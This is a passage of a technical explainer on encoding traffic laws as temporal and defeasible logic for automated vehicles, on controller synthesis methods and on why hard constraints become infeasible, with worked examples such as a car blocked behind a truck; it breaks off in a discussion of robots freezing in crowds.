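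A threshold or rule may also be correct in only one place. Most American states allow a right turn at a red light, while some countries forbid it. Manas and colleagues report that some researchers want a large language model to read the local law as the car drives. That would let one system work in many countries, but the model might invent a rule or misread an exception. Under a more cautious proposal, legal experts would write rules in a restricted form of English, which software would then convert to temporal logic in a fixed way. According to the survey, most research still covers only part of a traffic code, such as motorway driving or basic signals.

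### Exceptions

Temporal logic handles a known exception by adding its negation to the "if" part of the rule:

G( situation ∧ ¬exception₁ ∧ ¬exception₂ ⇒ required behaviour )

Esterle and colleagues write the German ban on passing on the right as a temporal logic formula. The exceptions include acceleration lanes, lanes that diverge from the main road, and dense traffic, which they define as at least eight vehicles within 20 m.

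Turning a traffic rule into a formula requires someone to have listed its exceptions. The distance rule in the StVO, Germany's road traffic regulations, requires drivers to keep a sufficient distance "as a rule", which implies exceptions without naming any. Esterle and colleagues' formula omits these words and applies the rule at every moment. Maierhofer and colleagues supply one exception, for vehicles that cut in.

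Software that extracts rules from driving manuals can miss conditions and exceptions even when the manuals state them. In *Semi-Automated Synthesis of Driving Rules*, Ortiz Barbosa, Gilpin and Cardenas used software to extract "if–then" rules from American and Australian manuals, and 539 of the 708 rules needed correction by hand. One manual advises drivers who are in an intersection when they see an emergency vehicle to continue through. The software dropped the emergency vehicle, which left a rule that anyone in an intersection should continue through it. Ohio's manual requires driving on the right half of the road, but lists exceptions, including when an obstruction makes it necessary to drive left of centre. The software couldn't read lists of this kind, so it missed that exception, which matters directly for a car stuck behind a truck.

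Defeasible logic treats a rule as a default, whose conclusion holds unless another fact defeats it. For example, a program concludes that a vehicle at a stop sign must stop, but withdraws that conclusion if a new input identifies the vehicle as an ambulance on a call. Nobody has to rewrite the rule. In temporal logic, as in ordinary logic, adding a fact never cancels a conclusion that already follows.

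Deontic logic can express obligation, permission and prohibition. If a car drives on, "the car stops" is false, but "the car ought to stop" can still be true. Manas and colleagues note that early work on traffic rules used deontic logic because it can treat laws as obligations that a driver may sometimes be justified in violating.

In *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Sartor and Wyner encode the junction rules of the UK Highway Code as a logic program. The Code uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for advice that isn't binding but can count as evidence in court. For example, a driver must stop behind the line at a stop sign, and should give way to pedestrians waiting to cross a road the driver is turning into. The program preserves this distinction, while a list of hard constraints gives both rules the same force.

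One approach is to write the rules in Logical English, a restricted form of English that software translates into the programming language Prolog. In this version of the stop rule, a vehicle at a junction that sees a stop sign and a solid white line must stop behind the line unless an exception applies. Separate rules define the exceptions, which cover emergency vehicles and any vehicle with a justification. A programmer can add another exception without changing the stop rule. If Prolog can't prove that any exception applies, the vehicle must stop.

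Sartor and Wyner accept that nobody can list every abnormal situation in advance, so they add a second program, the validator, which acts as a police officer or judge. When a camera detects a violation, the vehicle sends the validator its view of the scene and its reasons, and the validator decides whether to impose a penalty. This is closer to how courts treat human drivers, but the review happens after the event, so the car still has to decide whether to break the rule.

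That decision is the weakest part of the framework. In the example code, any justification counts as an exception, including being in a hurry. If the vehicle detects nobody it might hit, it may speed or skip a stop. Sartor and Wyner call this a proof of concept and report no measurements of how well it works. Their stop rule also doesn't specify how long to stop, and it omits the Code's instruction to wait for a safe gap. It determines whether an action is permitted in the present scene, but a controller that plans the next ten seconds also needs the timing that temporal logic provides.

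The two approaches can be combined. Manas and colleagues describe a framework that keeps temporal logic but structures each rule as a base rule with layers of exceptions. The base rule might forbid crossing a solid line, and an exception might allow it to pass a stalled vehicle "with caution". This covers the blocked lane, provided that someone can define "with caution".

### Why literal rules conflict more often

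Leaving out an exception can only make a rule stricter. If e is the exception, every drive that satisfies "if p, then q" also satisfies "if p and not e, then q", but some drives satisfy only the second. When rules are joined with "and", a drive must satisfy all of them, so each missing exception can rule out more drives. In some situations no drive satisfies all the rules, even though a driver, a police officer and a judge would all see a lawful option.

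The blocked lane may be such a case. Suppose the line rule had an exception like Ohio's:

G[0,10] (¬obstructed ⇒ e ≤ 0)

The truck obstructs the lane, so the rule no longer limits e, the distance over the line. The car can pass with full clearance and satisfy all three rules. But Ohio's exception applies only when an obstruction makes it *necessary* to drive left of centre, and a car can nearly always wait. An engineer would have to decide how long a wait makes crossing necessary, and the law doesn't give a number for that either.

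Written traffic rules sometimes conflict. On German motorways, traffic on the main carriageway has right of way over merging traffic. Where a lane ends, the "zipper" rule requires drivers in the continuing lane to let the others in one at a time. Esterle and colleagues point out that the German traffic code (StVO) doesn't make the zipper rule an exception to right of way, so the two rules contradict each other. Courts have often split the blame between the drivers when such merges end in accidents. People still manage these merges, and only about 1% of vehicles in the German recordings broke the zipper rule. But a controller that has to satisfy both rules literally may find no plan.

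Turning a traffic law into a formula doesn't always make it stricter. The ban on moving back too early is looser than the duty it replaced, and the junction rules leave out pedestrians, cyclists and police officers' signals. The low compliance figures don't prove that the law has unwritten exceptions, because most of the drivers who followed too closely could presumably have slowed down. Maierhofer and colleagues expect automated vehicles to be able to follow the rules without disturbing traffic because they react faster. Faster reactions help with following distances, but they don't make up for exceptions missing from a formula. Manas and colleagues are less confident, and warn that very strict vehicles could hold up traffic or encourage aggressive drivers to exploit them.

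## Computing a controller that obeys a formula

Checking a recorded drive against a formula is fairly easy, because the software only has to evaluate the formula on existing data. A controller instead has to find inputs that will make the formula true, a problem engineers call synthesis. According to Wongpiromsarn and colleagues, synthesis produces either a strategy that guarantees the specification or evidence that no such strategy exists.

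Three methods are in wide use. Automaton-based planning searches a finite map of the system's moves. Mixed-integer optimisation turns the formula into constraints for a numerical solver. Control barrier functions correct the commands of an existing controller from moment to moment.

### Automata and finite maps

Automaton-based planning starts from an LTL formula and a map that divides the robot's surroundings into cells. Four cells are enough for the car behind the truck:

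- **Behind:** the car's own lane, behind the truck.
- **Truck:** the part of the lane that the truck occupies.
- **Opposite:** the stretch of the opposite lane beside the truck.
- **Past:** the car's own lane beyond the truck.

At each step the car can stay in its cell. It can also move from Behind to Truck or Opposite, and from either of those to Past. The map contains the move into the truck because the formula will rule it out:

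□¬truck ∧ ◇past

Software then translates the formula into an automaton, a graph that tracks a run's progress in satisfying the formula. The automaton for this formula needs three states. It starts in "waiting", changes to "done" when the car reaches Past, and changes permanently to "broken" if the car ever enters Truck. In general, the translation splits each formula into a part about now and a part about the next step. For example, "p until q" is true now if q is true now, or if p is true now and "p until q" is true at the next step. Each state stands for a set of obligations still to be met, and the number of states can grow exponentially with the length of the formula.

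The next step combines the map with the automaton. Each combined state is a pair, such as (Behind, waiting), and there are 4 × 3 = 12 pairs. Starting from (Behind, waiting), the car can reach only five of them. A search finds this path:

(Behind, waiting) → (Opposite, waiting) → (Past, done) → (Past, done) → …

LTL formulas describe endless runs, so the search can't stop when it reaches a final state. A run succeeds if it visits an accepting state infinitely often, as *Automatic Trajectory Synthesis for Real-Time Temporal Logic* (Rodrigues da Silva, Kurtz and Lin, 2020) explains. The search therefore looks for a path to an accepting state and a loop that returns to it. For the car, the loop is staying in Past. For a delivery robot that must keep returning to its depot, it would be a round trip.

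Once the formula includes the rule against crossing the double line, □¬opposite, entering Opposite also leads to "broken". The search then examines every pair the car can reach without finding an accepting one, which proves that no plan on the map satisfies the formula.

The search is quick, taking time roughly proportional to the number of pairs and moves. The main difficulty is the size of the map. If engineers divide each state variable into ten intervals, two variables give 100 cells and five give 100,000. According to Rodrigues da Silva and colleagues, methods that build such a map in advance are usually limited to systems with fewer than five continuous state variables. Their method avoids most of this work. A logic solver proposes a sequence of regions, and a linear program (an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints) checks whether the system can move through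 them. If it can't, the logic solver rules out that sequence and proposes another.

An ordinary automaton counts steps rather than seconds, so deadlines require a timed automaton, which also has clocks that it can reset and compare with time limits. *Signal Temporal Logic Motion Planning via Graphs of Convex Sets* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides ready-made timed automata for common STL patterns, each with at most five states, however long the time interval. Joining two patterns with "or" adds their numbers of states, but joining them with "and" multiplies them. Three rules joined with "and" can produce up to 5³ = 125 states, and ten rules nearly ten million. This growth particularly affects safety specifications, which tend to be long lists of rules joined with "and".

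### Reactive synthesis

A fixed path is enough only if nothing else on the road can interfere. Reactive synthesis treats the problem as a game between the controller and its environment, and looks for a strategy that satisfies the specification whatever the environment does. A specification is realizable if such a strategy exists.

Suppose vehicles sometimes come the other way. At each step, the car first sees whether an oncoming vehicle will occupy Opposite, and then makes its own move. Crossing the line is allowed again, but the car must never share the cell with an oncoming vehicle:

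□¬truck ∧ □¬(opposite ∧ oncoming) ∧ ◇past

Software can solve this game by working backwards from the goal:

1. Past is a winning cell because the car has already reached its goal.
2. Opposite is also winning, because from there the car can always move to Past, even if an oncoming vehicle appears.
3. Behind is not winning. The car can enter Opposite only when it is clear, and the environment can send an oncoming vehicle at every step.

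The specification is therefore unrealizable, although a plan for an empty road exists. Most drivers would object that traffic always lets up in the end. An assume-guarantee specification makes this expectation explicit, in the form "if the environment behaves thus, the robot does this":

□◇clear ⇒ □◇past

If the opposite lane is clear again and again, the car will be past the truck again and again. Since the car can stay in Past, this amounts to getting there once. The two collision rules remain outside the implication, so the car must obey them even if the traffic never clears. With the assumption added, the specification is realizable. The result is a table of responses instead of a path:

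| Car's cell | Opposite is clear | A vehicle is coming |
|---|---|---|
| Behind | move to Opposite | wait |
| Opposite | move to Past | move to Past |
| Past | stay | stay |

The assumptions have to match the timing of the manoeuvre. If the car needed two steps beside the truck, an oncoming vehicle could appear during the second step. The engineer would also have to assume that every gap in the traffic lasts at least two steps, and the car would have to enter at the start of a gap.

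Ghosh and colleagues point out that an unrealizable specification may have requirements that are too strong, assumptions that are too weak, or both. Strengthening an assumption is often easier because it leaves the requirements alone, but it only narrows the cases that the guarantee covers. If the real environment breaks the assumption, the implication is true whatever the car does. The synthesized controller then need not behave sensibly, so it matters which rules an engineer places inside the implication.

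Solving a game is much harder than finding a path. Pnueli and Rosner proved in 1989 that synthesis from LTL can take doubly exponential time, on the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a formula of length n. For n = 5, this is about four billion. One exponential comes from translating the formula into an automaton, and the other from removing guesses from that automaton, because a controller must act before it can see which guess about the future was right.

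Engineers usually avoid this cost by using a restricted part of LTL called GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1". A GR(1) specification may contain starting conditions, rules that relate one step to the next, and goals of this form:

(□◇a₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇aₘ) ⇒ (□◇g₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇gₙ)

The a's are things the environment must do repeatedly, and the g's are things the robot must do repeatedly. The oncoming traffic example fits this pattern, with one of each. Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar showed in 2006 that GR(1) synthesis time grows at most with the cube of the number of states. This is a large improvement, but the number of states doubles with every true-or-false fact in the model, so 20 facts give about a million states.

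### Writing a formula as optimisation constraints

Optimisation avoids the map by working directly with positions and speeds. Raman, Donzé and colleagues first published one such approach in 2014 and describe it in *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2017). Software turns an STL formula, a model of the system, its current state and a cost function into a mixed-integer linear program, a linear optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The solution is the sequence of inputs that minimises the cost function while satisfying the formula.

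The difficult part is that robustness consists of minimums and maximums, which a linear program can't express directly. Let r₁ to rₙ be the margins at successive steps, and let r be their minimum. Raman and colleagues introduce a variable pᵢ for each margin, which must be 0 or 1, and a large constant M. In slightly simplified form, the constraints are:

- p₁ + … + pₙ = 1
- r ≤ rᵢ, for every i
- r ≥ rᵢ − M · (1 − pᵢ), for every i

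Exactly one of the p's equals 1. For its margin, the last line becomes r ≥ rᵢ, which together with r ≤ rᵢ means r = rᵢ. For every other margin, the last line becomes r ≥ rᵢ − M, which is no restriction if M is large enough. Engineers call this the big-M method.

The earlier example had margins of 7, 4, 1 and 3 m. If the solver sets p₁ = 1, the constraints require r to be at least 7 and at most 1, which is impossible. Only p₃ = 1 works, and it gives the correct minimum of 1 m. A maximum uses the same constraints with the inequalities reversed.

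The p's are binary variables, and they account for most of the computing time. With n of them, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations. Solvers avoid trying them all by using branch and bound. The solver first allows each binary variable to take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy and gives an optimistic estimate of the best result. It then fixes one variable at 0 and at 1 in turn, estimates again, and discards any branch whose estimate is worse than a solution it already has.

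Large values of M make these estimates poor. For the rule "eventually at least 10 m", the example's margins were 2, −1, −4 and −2 m, so the true maximum is 2 m. With M = 100 and fractional p's, the constraints allow a value of almost 74 m. The solver can't discard many branches with such a poor estimate. Chen and colleagues say that weak estimates caused by big-M constraints are one reason earlier methods are slow.

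### How the binary variables multiply

Some rules need no binary variables. Requiring the smallest margin to be at least zero means requiring every margin to be at least zero, which is a list of ordinary constraints. Raman and colleagues prove that a formula made only of linear inequalities, "and" and "always" adds no binary variables, so adding such a formula to an otherwise easy problem keeps it easy. The clearance and line rules are of this kind when the car is beside the truck.

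Binary variables become necessary when the formula offers a choice. "Or" offers a choice between conditions, and "eventually" between moments. Avoiding an obstacle also involves a choice, because the car may be to the left or right of it, in front of it or behind it.

*Mixed-Integer Programming for Signal Temporal Logic with Fewer Binary Variables* (Kurtz and Lin, 2022) uses this observation to reduce the number of binary variables. Its method introduces them only for choices and numbers the options in binary. Picking one moment out of 21 then takes five variables instead of 21, since five binary digits can represent any number up to 31.

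The next table gives the number of binary variables for two specifications from earlier sections, using half-second time steps. The blocked-lane specification combines the clearance, line and progress rules. The ambulance rule applies for one minute. If an ambulance appears during that time, the car must start making room within ten seconds and keep doing so for five seconds.

| How the software writes the formula | Blocked lane | Ambulance rule |
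|---|---|---|
| A variable for every value in each minimum or maximum | 66 | 4,455 |
| A variable for every inequality at every step | 63 | 302 |
| Numbered choices | 5 | 605 |

Each blocked-lane rule covers 21 measurements, so the counts in the first two rows are about three times 21. Doubling the time limit would roughly double those counts but add only one variable to the third row.

The ambulance rule is larger mainly because its operators are nested. "Within ten seconds" applies anew at each of the 121 moments in the minute, so the solver needs 121 separate choices, each among 21 moments. These choices alone take 121 × 21 = 2,541 variables in the first row. The numbered version needs five variables per choice, or 605 in total, which is more than in the second row. Kurtz and Lin acknowledge that their method can need more variables than the standard one when a formula has few inequalities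 but many nested choices.

### Using the constraints inside model predictive control

In principle, a controller can solve this problem once and carry out the whole plan. In MPC it solves the problem again at every step, which can cause trouble with deadlines. Suppose the car must pass the truck within ten seconds and replans every half second. If each new plan started a new ten-second period, the car could delay forever even though every plan satisfied the formula.

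Raman and colleagues prevent this by including the past in the problem. At each step, the solver treats past states and inputs as fixed and chooses only the remaining ones, so the deadline does not move. The planning horizon must be at least as long as the formula's bound. For a rule that must hold forever, such as "always respond to an ambulance within ten seconds", the controller keeps a moving record of the past and plans over twice the bound of the inner formula. With ten seconds to respond and five seconds to hold the position, the bound is 15 s, so each plan covers 30 s, or 60 half-second steps.

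If the solver succeeds at every step, the resulting endless run provably satisfies the rule. The proof also assumes that the controller can predict disturbances exactly over the whole horizon. This may be reasonable for a building's occupancy schedule, but it isn't for another driver's behavior.

Ghosh and colleagues describe a version for unpredictable disturbances. It looks for inputs that satisfy the formula for every disturbance the assumptions permit, and chooses those with the lowest worst-case cost. There are usually infinitely many permitted disturbances, so the software works in a loop. It finds a plan that works for a few of them, searches for a permitted disturbance that makes the plan fail, adds that disturbance to the list and plans again. Smith and Leahy (2026), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, note that such loops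 are incomplete, meaning they can miss a solution that exists.

This worst-case version can also be stricter than the game with the oncoming traffic, because it fixes the whole sequence of inputs in advance. No fixed sequence can guarantee that the car passes the truck safely, since an oncoming vehicle might arrive at the step when the car pulls out. The table of responses works because the car can check for oncoming traffic before it pulls out. Replanning at every step gives an MPC controller some of this ability to react.

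### Solution times

Published solution times range from a fraction of a second to more than two hours. Kurtz and Lin timed four planning tasks for a simulated robot moving in two dimensions. They compared the standard encoding, which uses one variable per inequality per step, with their own encoding, which numbers the choices. Times are in seconds.

| Task | Standard, 25 steps | Numbered, 25 steps | Standard, 50 steps | Numbered, 50 steps |
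|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit one of two targets, then a goal | 0.66 | 0.58 | 749 | 13.3 |
| Pass through narrow gaps | 2.27 | 5.92 | 169 | 158 |
| Visit one target from each of five pairs | 3.36 | 16.8 | over 7,500 | 2,666 |
| Collect keys to open doors | 8.46 | 8.75 | over 7,500 | 1,392 |

With the standard encoding, doubling the horizon made the first task take more than a thousand times longer to solve. The numbered encoding was faster on all four tasks at 50 steps, but slower on three of them at 25 steps. Kurtz and Lin suspect that the solver can use the extra variables to simplify short problems before it starts searching.

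The number of variables alone doesn't predict solving time. Raman and colleagues tested four small formulas with both a true-or-false encoding and one that calculates robustness exactly. Three of the formulas took less than 0.14 s with either encoding. The fourth, which had one "eventually" nested inside another, took 0.2 s with the first encoding and 238.6 s with the second. Its exact encoding had only about 4% more constraints than the third formula's but took over 1,700 times longer to solve, and the researchers could not say exactly why.

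More recent comparisons show a similar spread. Chen and colleagues tested a mixed-integer MPC program on six two-dimensional planning tasks. It solved the easiest in 0.2 s, faster than their own method, but took 866 s and 3,017 s on two others and failed to solve the remaining three within two hours. Their own method, which searches for a path through a combination of a timed automaton and a map of convex regions, solved all six in 0.4 to 33 s. It also planned a movement for a simulated humanoid robot with 30 joint variables in about 10 s. These times exclude preparing the automaton and the map, which the software can do in advance if the task stays the same.

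Smith and Leahy replaced the mixed-integer solver with a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which searches through combinations of true and false values while checking the associated arithmetic. They compared solvers on 720 randomly generated tasks for teams of robots that move between places on a graph. Within the time limit, the SMT solver Z3 settled 679 tasks, the commercial mixed-integer solver Gurobi settled 695, and the open-source mixed-integer solver SCIP settled 471. Z3 had an advantage when the plan had to change. After the researchers blocked part of the planned route, it usually found a new plan in less than half the original solution time. However, the method models only travel between fixed places, not steering or braking.

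Whether these times are acceptable depends on the system. Raman and colleagues also controlled the heating of a simulated building, with a new plan every half hour. Setting up the problem took 4.1 s and solving it 0.15 s, well within the half hour. For a car that replans every half second, only the fastest times above would be short enough. The blocked lane has a simpler logical structure than a puzzle with keys and doors, so its time should be closer to the fastest ones. However, a specification for a whole city drive would contain many more rules.

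### Control barrier functions

The third method corrects the commands of a nominal controller instead of planning ahead. The nominal controller may be a human driver, a planner or a simple cruise control, and the method changes a command only when it would lead to a violation.

The designer writes a function h of the system's state that is positive inside the safe region, zero on its boundary and negative outside it. The controller may then choose only inputs that satisfy this condition, where α is a positive constant:

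dh/dt ≥ −α · h

The left-hand side is the rate at which h changes. Far inside the safe region h is large, so it can fall quickly. Near the boundary it can fall only slowly, and at the boundary it cannot fall at all. If the condition always holds, h can fall towards zero no faster than exponentially, so a system that starts in the safe region stays there. The car in the earlier proof by induction followed the same idea in discrete time, closing half of the remaining gap at each step.

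For example, suppose a car must stop at least 5 m behind a stationary truck, and can brake at up to 5 m/s². A first attempt might be h = gap − 5. But the rate of change of the gap depends on the car's speed, and the controller sets only the acceleration a. A better choice subtracts the car's braking distance:

h = gap − 5 − v²/(2 · 5)

At a speed of 10 m/s and a gap of 20 m, h = 20 − 5 − 10 = 5 m. Its rate of change is −v − v · a/5, which equals −10 − 2a. With α = 1 per second, the condition becomes −10 − 2a ≥ −5, so the car must brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder (a ≤ −2.5 m/s²).

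To choose the actual input u, the controller solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise (u − u_nominal)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α · h

If the nominal command is to keep a steady speed, the car brakes at 2.5 m/s² instead. If the nominal command is already to brake at 4 m/s², the car follows it. This optimization problem is called a quadratic program because its objective contains a square. Its constraints are linear in the input for the usual vehicle models, and it has no binary variables, so a computer can solve it many times a second.

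The constant α determines how early the correction begins. With α = 2, the car in the example could continue at 10 m/s for the moment but would have to brake harder later. At the boundary, where h = 0, the condition requires braking at exactly 5 m/s², the car's maximum. A designer who forgot to include the braking distance might write a condition that no available input satisfies.

A basic barrier function keeps the system in a fixed region, so it can express "always" but not "eventually". Lindemann and Dimarogonas (2020), in *Decentralized Control Barrier Functions for Coupled Multi-Agent Systems under Signal Temporal Logic*, use barriers that change with time, an idea they had applied to STL tasks in 2018. The progress rule F[0,10] (p ≥ 12) shows how this can work. The designer could choose:

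h = p − 0.12 · t²

If h stays at or above zero, the car has travelled at least 3 m after five seconds and 12 m after ten, so it meets the deadline. A car that starts from rest and accelerates steadily at 0.24 m/s² covers exactly these distances. The smooth minimum described earlier can combine several barriers into one, and keeping that barrier at or above zero satisfies every rule. Lindemann and Dimarogonas apply time-varying barriers to groups of robots in which each robot computes its own input, and they prove that the group satisfies its tasks. They present the method as a less demanding alternative to approaches that need heavy computation, and they test it in simulation.

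Barrier methods need less computation but are less flexible, because the designer has to decide in advance how the system will meet each deadline. A car that waits five seconds for oncoming traffic and then accelerates at 0.96 m/s² also passes the truck in time, but it violates the barrier above after the first moment. Rodrigues da Silva and colleagues also noted in 2020 that barrier methods covered only a part of STL without "or" or "always eventually", so they could not express that a warehouse robot should pick up one box or another, or that a drone should keep returning to its charger. *Control Barrier Functions for the Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks* (2025) aims to remove this restriction.

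Barrier functions also don't search for alternatives. A barrier that keeps the car 5 m behind the truck will stop it safely there but won't find the way around, so the nominal command often comes from a planner.

### What the guarantees depend on

All three methods guarantee that the controller will satisfy the formula, provided that the model is right and a solution exists.

Each method's model can be wrong in a different way. The four-cell map is accurate only if the car can get from Opposite to Past in one step, so another controller has to make sure it does. The optimisation methods usually check the formula only at separate moments, and Chen and colleagues warn that a plan can meet every constraint at those moments and still pass through a wall in between. If a vehicle's dynamics are nonlinear, Ghosh and colleagues replace them at each step with a linear approximation around the current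 state, and the plan satisfies the formula only for that approximation.

The car's barrier function assumed braking at 5 m/s². On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 16.7 m to stop from 10 m/s. At a gap of 20 m, the formula for h still gives a margin of 5 m. But even if the car brakes as hard as it can from that moment, it will stop 3.3 m behind the truck instead of the required 5 m.

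The other condition is that a solution exists, and a solver may find that none does. In Smith and Leahy's comparison, both Z3 and Gurobi found 541 of the 720 tasks infeasible, or about 75%. The tasks were random, so we can't infer from this how often carefully written traffic rules conflict. Gurobi also ran out of time on 25 tasks, and for a moving car a timeout would be little better than a report that no solution exists.

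No plan satisfies the clearance, line and progress rules together behind the truck, so none of the methods can find one. The map search ends without an accepting path, the mixed-integer solver reports infeasibility, and the quadratic program eventually has no input that satisfies all its conditions.

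## How hard constraints become impossible to satisfy

A solver returns "infeasible" both when a street is too narrow and when a pedestrian is too close to avoid. Some conflicts come from the rules themselves, and an engineer could find them before the car drives. Others depend on what other road users do, how fast the car is already going, or how far ahead its controller plans. The discussion of relaxed rules covers how software finds the conflicting rules.

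### Contradictory and unrealizable rules

Two formulas can contradict each other by logic alone, as the German zipper rule and the right of way on the main carriageway do when read literally. Other contradictions appear only when the formulas are combined with the system's dynamics. In the intersection example from Ghosh and colleagues, two cars approach at right angles, each starting from rest 1 m before the crossing point. The other car accelerates at 2 m/s². The controlled car must always accelerate at between 1.5 and 2.5 m/s², and the two cars must never both be within half a metre of the crossing point. The controlled car cannot meet both requirements.

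The other car occupies that zone from 0.71 s to 1.22 s after the start. The controlled car would have to accelerate at 6 m/s² or more to get through before then, or at 0.67 m/s² or less to arrive afterwards. No acceleration in the permitted range does either, although each rule is easy to satisfy on its own.

A specification can also be consistent, meaning that some drive satisfies it, and still be unrealizable. Ghosh and colleagues illustrate this with a race between two cars that start from rest. Whenever the other car is faster than 0.5 m/s, the controlled car must be too. The controlled car can accelerate at up to 1 m/s², and the other car at up to 2 m/s². If the other car accelerates at 0.5 m/s², the controlled car can keep the rule. If the other car accelerates at 2 m/s², it reaches 0.5 m/s after a quarter of a second, but the controlled car needs at least half a second, so it breaks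 the rule. A planner that assumed a gentle start would find a plan without detecting this problem.

### States from which no plan works

Rules that are compatible in general can still be impossible to satisfy from the system's current state. *Scenario MPC with STL Specifications and Pareto-Based Feasibility Repair* (Wu and Lyu, 2026) mentions a robot that must reach a place too far away to get to in time. The same formula would be feasible from a closer starting point.

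With vehicles, the present speed often decides the matter. Suppose a car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and can brake at 6 m/s². Stopping takes 15² / (2 · 6) = 18.75 m. A pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead, and there is no room to swerve. No plan satisfies "never hit a pedestrian", but the plans differ greatly in what they do to the pedestrian:

| Braking | Speed at impact | Share of the original kinetic energy |
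|---|---|---|
| None | 15 m/s | 100% |
| 3 m/s² | 11.6 m/s | 60% |
| 6 m/s² | 6.7 m/s | 20% |

A hard constraint rules out all three plans, because "never hit" is false in each. The solver therefore returns no input, even though full braking is the best choice. If the software's fallback is to brake as hard as it can, the car hits the pedestrian at 6.7 m/s. If the fallback is to repeat the last command while waiting for a solution, the car may hit the pedestrian at 15 m/s.

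Robotics researchers call a state like this, in which every available input leads to a collision, an inevitable collision state. A controller that avoids these states never has to choose among collisions. If the car had been travelling at 13.4 m/s, only 1.6 m/s slower, it could have stopped within 15 m. But to choose a safe speed, the designer has to decide in advance where a pedestrian might appear. If someone could step out from behind any parked van just 5 m ahead, the car could never exceed 7.7 m/s (28 km/h) beside a row of vans.

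### Losing feasibility along the way

An MPC controller solves a new problem at every step, so finding a solution now doesn't ensure that one will exist half a second later. *Formal Synthesis of Control Strategies for Positive Monotone Systems* defines a controller as recursively feasible if each control it selects leaves the next problem feasible.

 

A controller can lose this property if its planning horizon is too short. Suppose the car drives at 15 m/s towards a stationary truck. Its controller plans one second ahead in half-second steps, with a soft objective to maintain speed and one hard rule that the car must not reach the truck.

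| Gap to truck | Speed | Distance needed to stop | Does a one-second plan exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 15 m/s | 18.75 m | yes, at constant speed |
| 22.5 m | 15 m/s | 18.75 m | yes, at constant speed |
| 15 m | 15 m/s | 18.75 m | yes, with braking |
| 8.25 m | 12 m/s | 12 m | no |

When the gap is 15 m, a crash is already inevitable, but the solver still finds a plan that breaks no rule within its one-second horizon. Full braking for that second takes the car 12 m and leaves it 3 m from the truck, still moving at 9 m/s. The solver reports infeasibility only at the next step. The mistake came at 22.5 m, when the car could still have stopped but kept its speed. A three-second horizon would have prevented this mistake at speeds up to 15 m/s, because the plan would have had time for a complete stop even after the first step. The simulation in *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive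 Control* fails in the same way. With a five-step horizon, the controller finds a solution for the first five iterations and then finds none.

Disturbances can also make the constraints infeasible, even when the horizon is long enough. Suppose the car starts braking 19 m from the truck, with 0.25 m to spare. For the first half second it crosses a wet patch and slows at only 4 m/s². It is then 12 m from the truck, moving at 13 m/s, but needs 14.1 m to stop. *Robust Temporal Logic Model Predictive Control* (2015) notes that infeasibility often arises in systems with large disturbances and in underactuated systems, which have fewer control inputs than independent motions. Wu and Lyu add that a new road user or an unexpected event can make the rules infeasible during a drive.

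### Barrier functions that share the same tyres

Control barrier functions can also conflict, even if each one is correct on its own. Suppose a car enters a bend with a stationary vehicle ahead. The barrier for that vehicle requires braking at 4 m/s², and the barrier for the edge of the lane requires a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s². The tyres can supply a combined acceleration of at most 5 m/s². The two required accelerations are at right angles, so they combine to √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 m/s². The car could satisfy either barrier alone, but the quadratic program that enforces both has no solution.

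The designer can avoid this by building each barrier to require at most 3.5 m/s², since √(3.5² + 3.5²) is just under 5. The car then has to brake earlier, even on a straight road where it needs no grip for steering. From 10 m/s, it allows 14.3 m for stopping instead of 10 m.

### When an assumption is false

A specification of the form "assumption implies guarantee" can fail without the error message that an infeasible problem produces. If the environment breaks the assumption, the robot satisfies the formula whatever it does. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction.

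In the race example, Ghosh and colleagues assume that the other car's acceleration always stays between 0 and 2 m/s². If its driver brakes once, the assumption is false for the entire drive. The controlled car then satisfies the specification even if it ignores every rule in the guarantee, including before the other driver braked.

Robustness values can make a crash look like good driving when a rule's assumption is broken. "If A, then B" means "not A, or B", so its robustness is the larger of B's robustness and the negative of A's. For example, a rule might require that if the vehicle ahead never brakes harder than 8 m/s², the car never hits it. If the vehicle ahead brakes at 10 m/s² and the car hits it because it needed one more metre to stop, the assumption has a robustness of −2 and the guarantee has −1. The rule's robustness is then +2, the larger of −1 and +2. It would be even higher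 if the vehicle ahead had braked harder.

Synthesis software may even return a controller that makes the assumption false. In the earlier example with oncoming traffic, the car had to pass the truck if the opposite lane was clear again and again. If the car could edge over the line and permanently block an oncoming vehicle, the lane would never clear, and the car would satisfy the formula without ever passing the truck.

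For rules that apply at each step, a stricter form helps:

□(assumption true at every step so far ⇒ guarantee true now)

With this formula, another driver's lapse no longer excuses a violation the car has already committed. But after the lapse, the formula still requires nothing of the car. A rule that must always apply has to be written outside the implication, where it can again become impossible to satisfy.

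### Stopping and the freezing robot problem

Stopping is the usual fallback and often limits the harm, but it can shift the risk to someone else. Wu and Lyu point out that braking hard may reduce a car's own immediate collision risk while endangering a vehicle close behind.

A robot in a crowd may stop even when a way through exists. Trautman and Krause (2010) studied this "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. Once the crowd is complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stands still or makes unnecessary detours.

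Researchers disagree about whether uncertainty makes robots freeze in crowds. A planner that predicts each pedestrian separately becomes less certain the further ahead it looks, so the areas where people might be grow until they cover the floor. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) lists this "uncertainty explosion" as one cause of freezing, but Trautman and Krause concluded that neither the individual predictions nor their uncertainty had much to do with it.

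Trautman argues in his thesis that better prediction helps a robot only up to a certain crowd density. Even if the robot knew exactly where everyone was going to walk, each additional person would take up more of the fixed floor area, so even the best path would get worse without limit as the crowd grew. Uncertainty about where people will walk can only make the path worse.

Suppose four people, each 0.5 m wide, walk towards a robot side by side and evenly spaced in a corridor 3 m wide. They leave five gaps of 0.2 m, and a robot 0.6 m wide can't fit through any of them, even with perfect predictions. But the gaps add up to 1 m, so the robot could pass if the people moved a little closer together.

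People get through crowds by making room for one another, which Trautman and Krause call joint collision avoidance. Their remedy is to include this behaviour in the robot's predictions:

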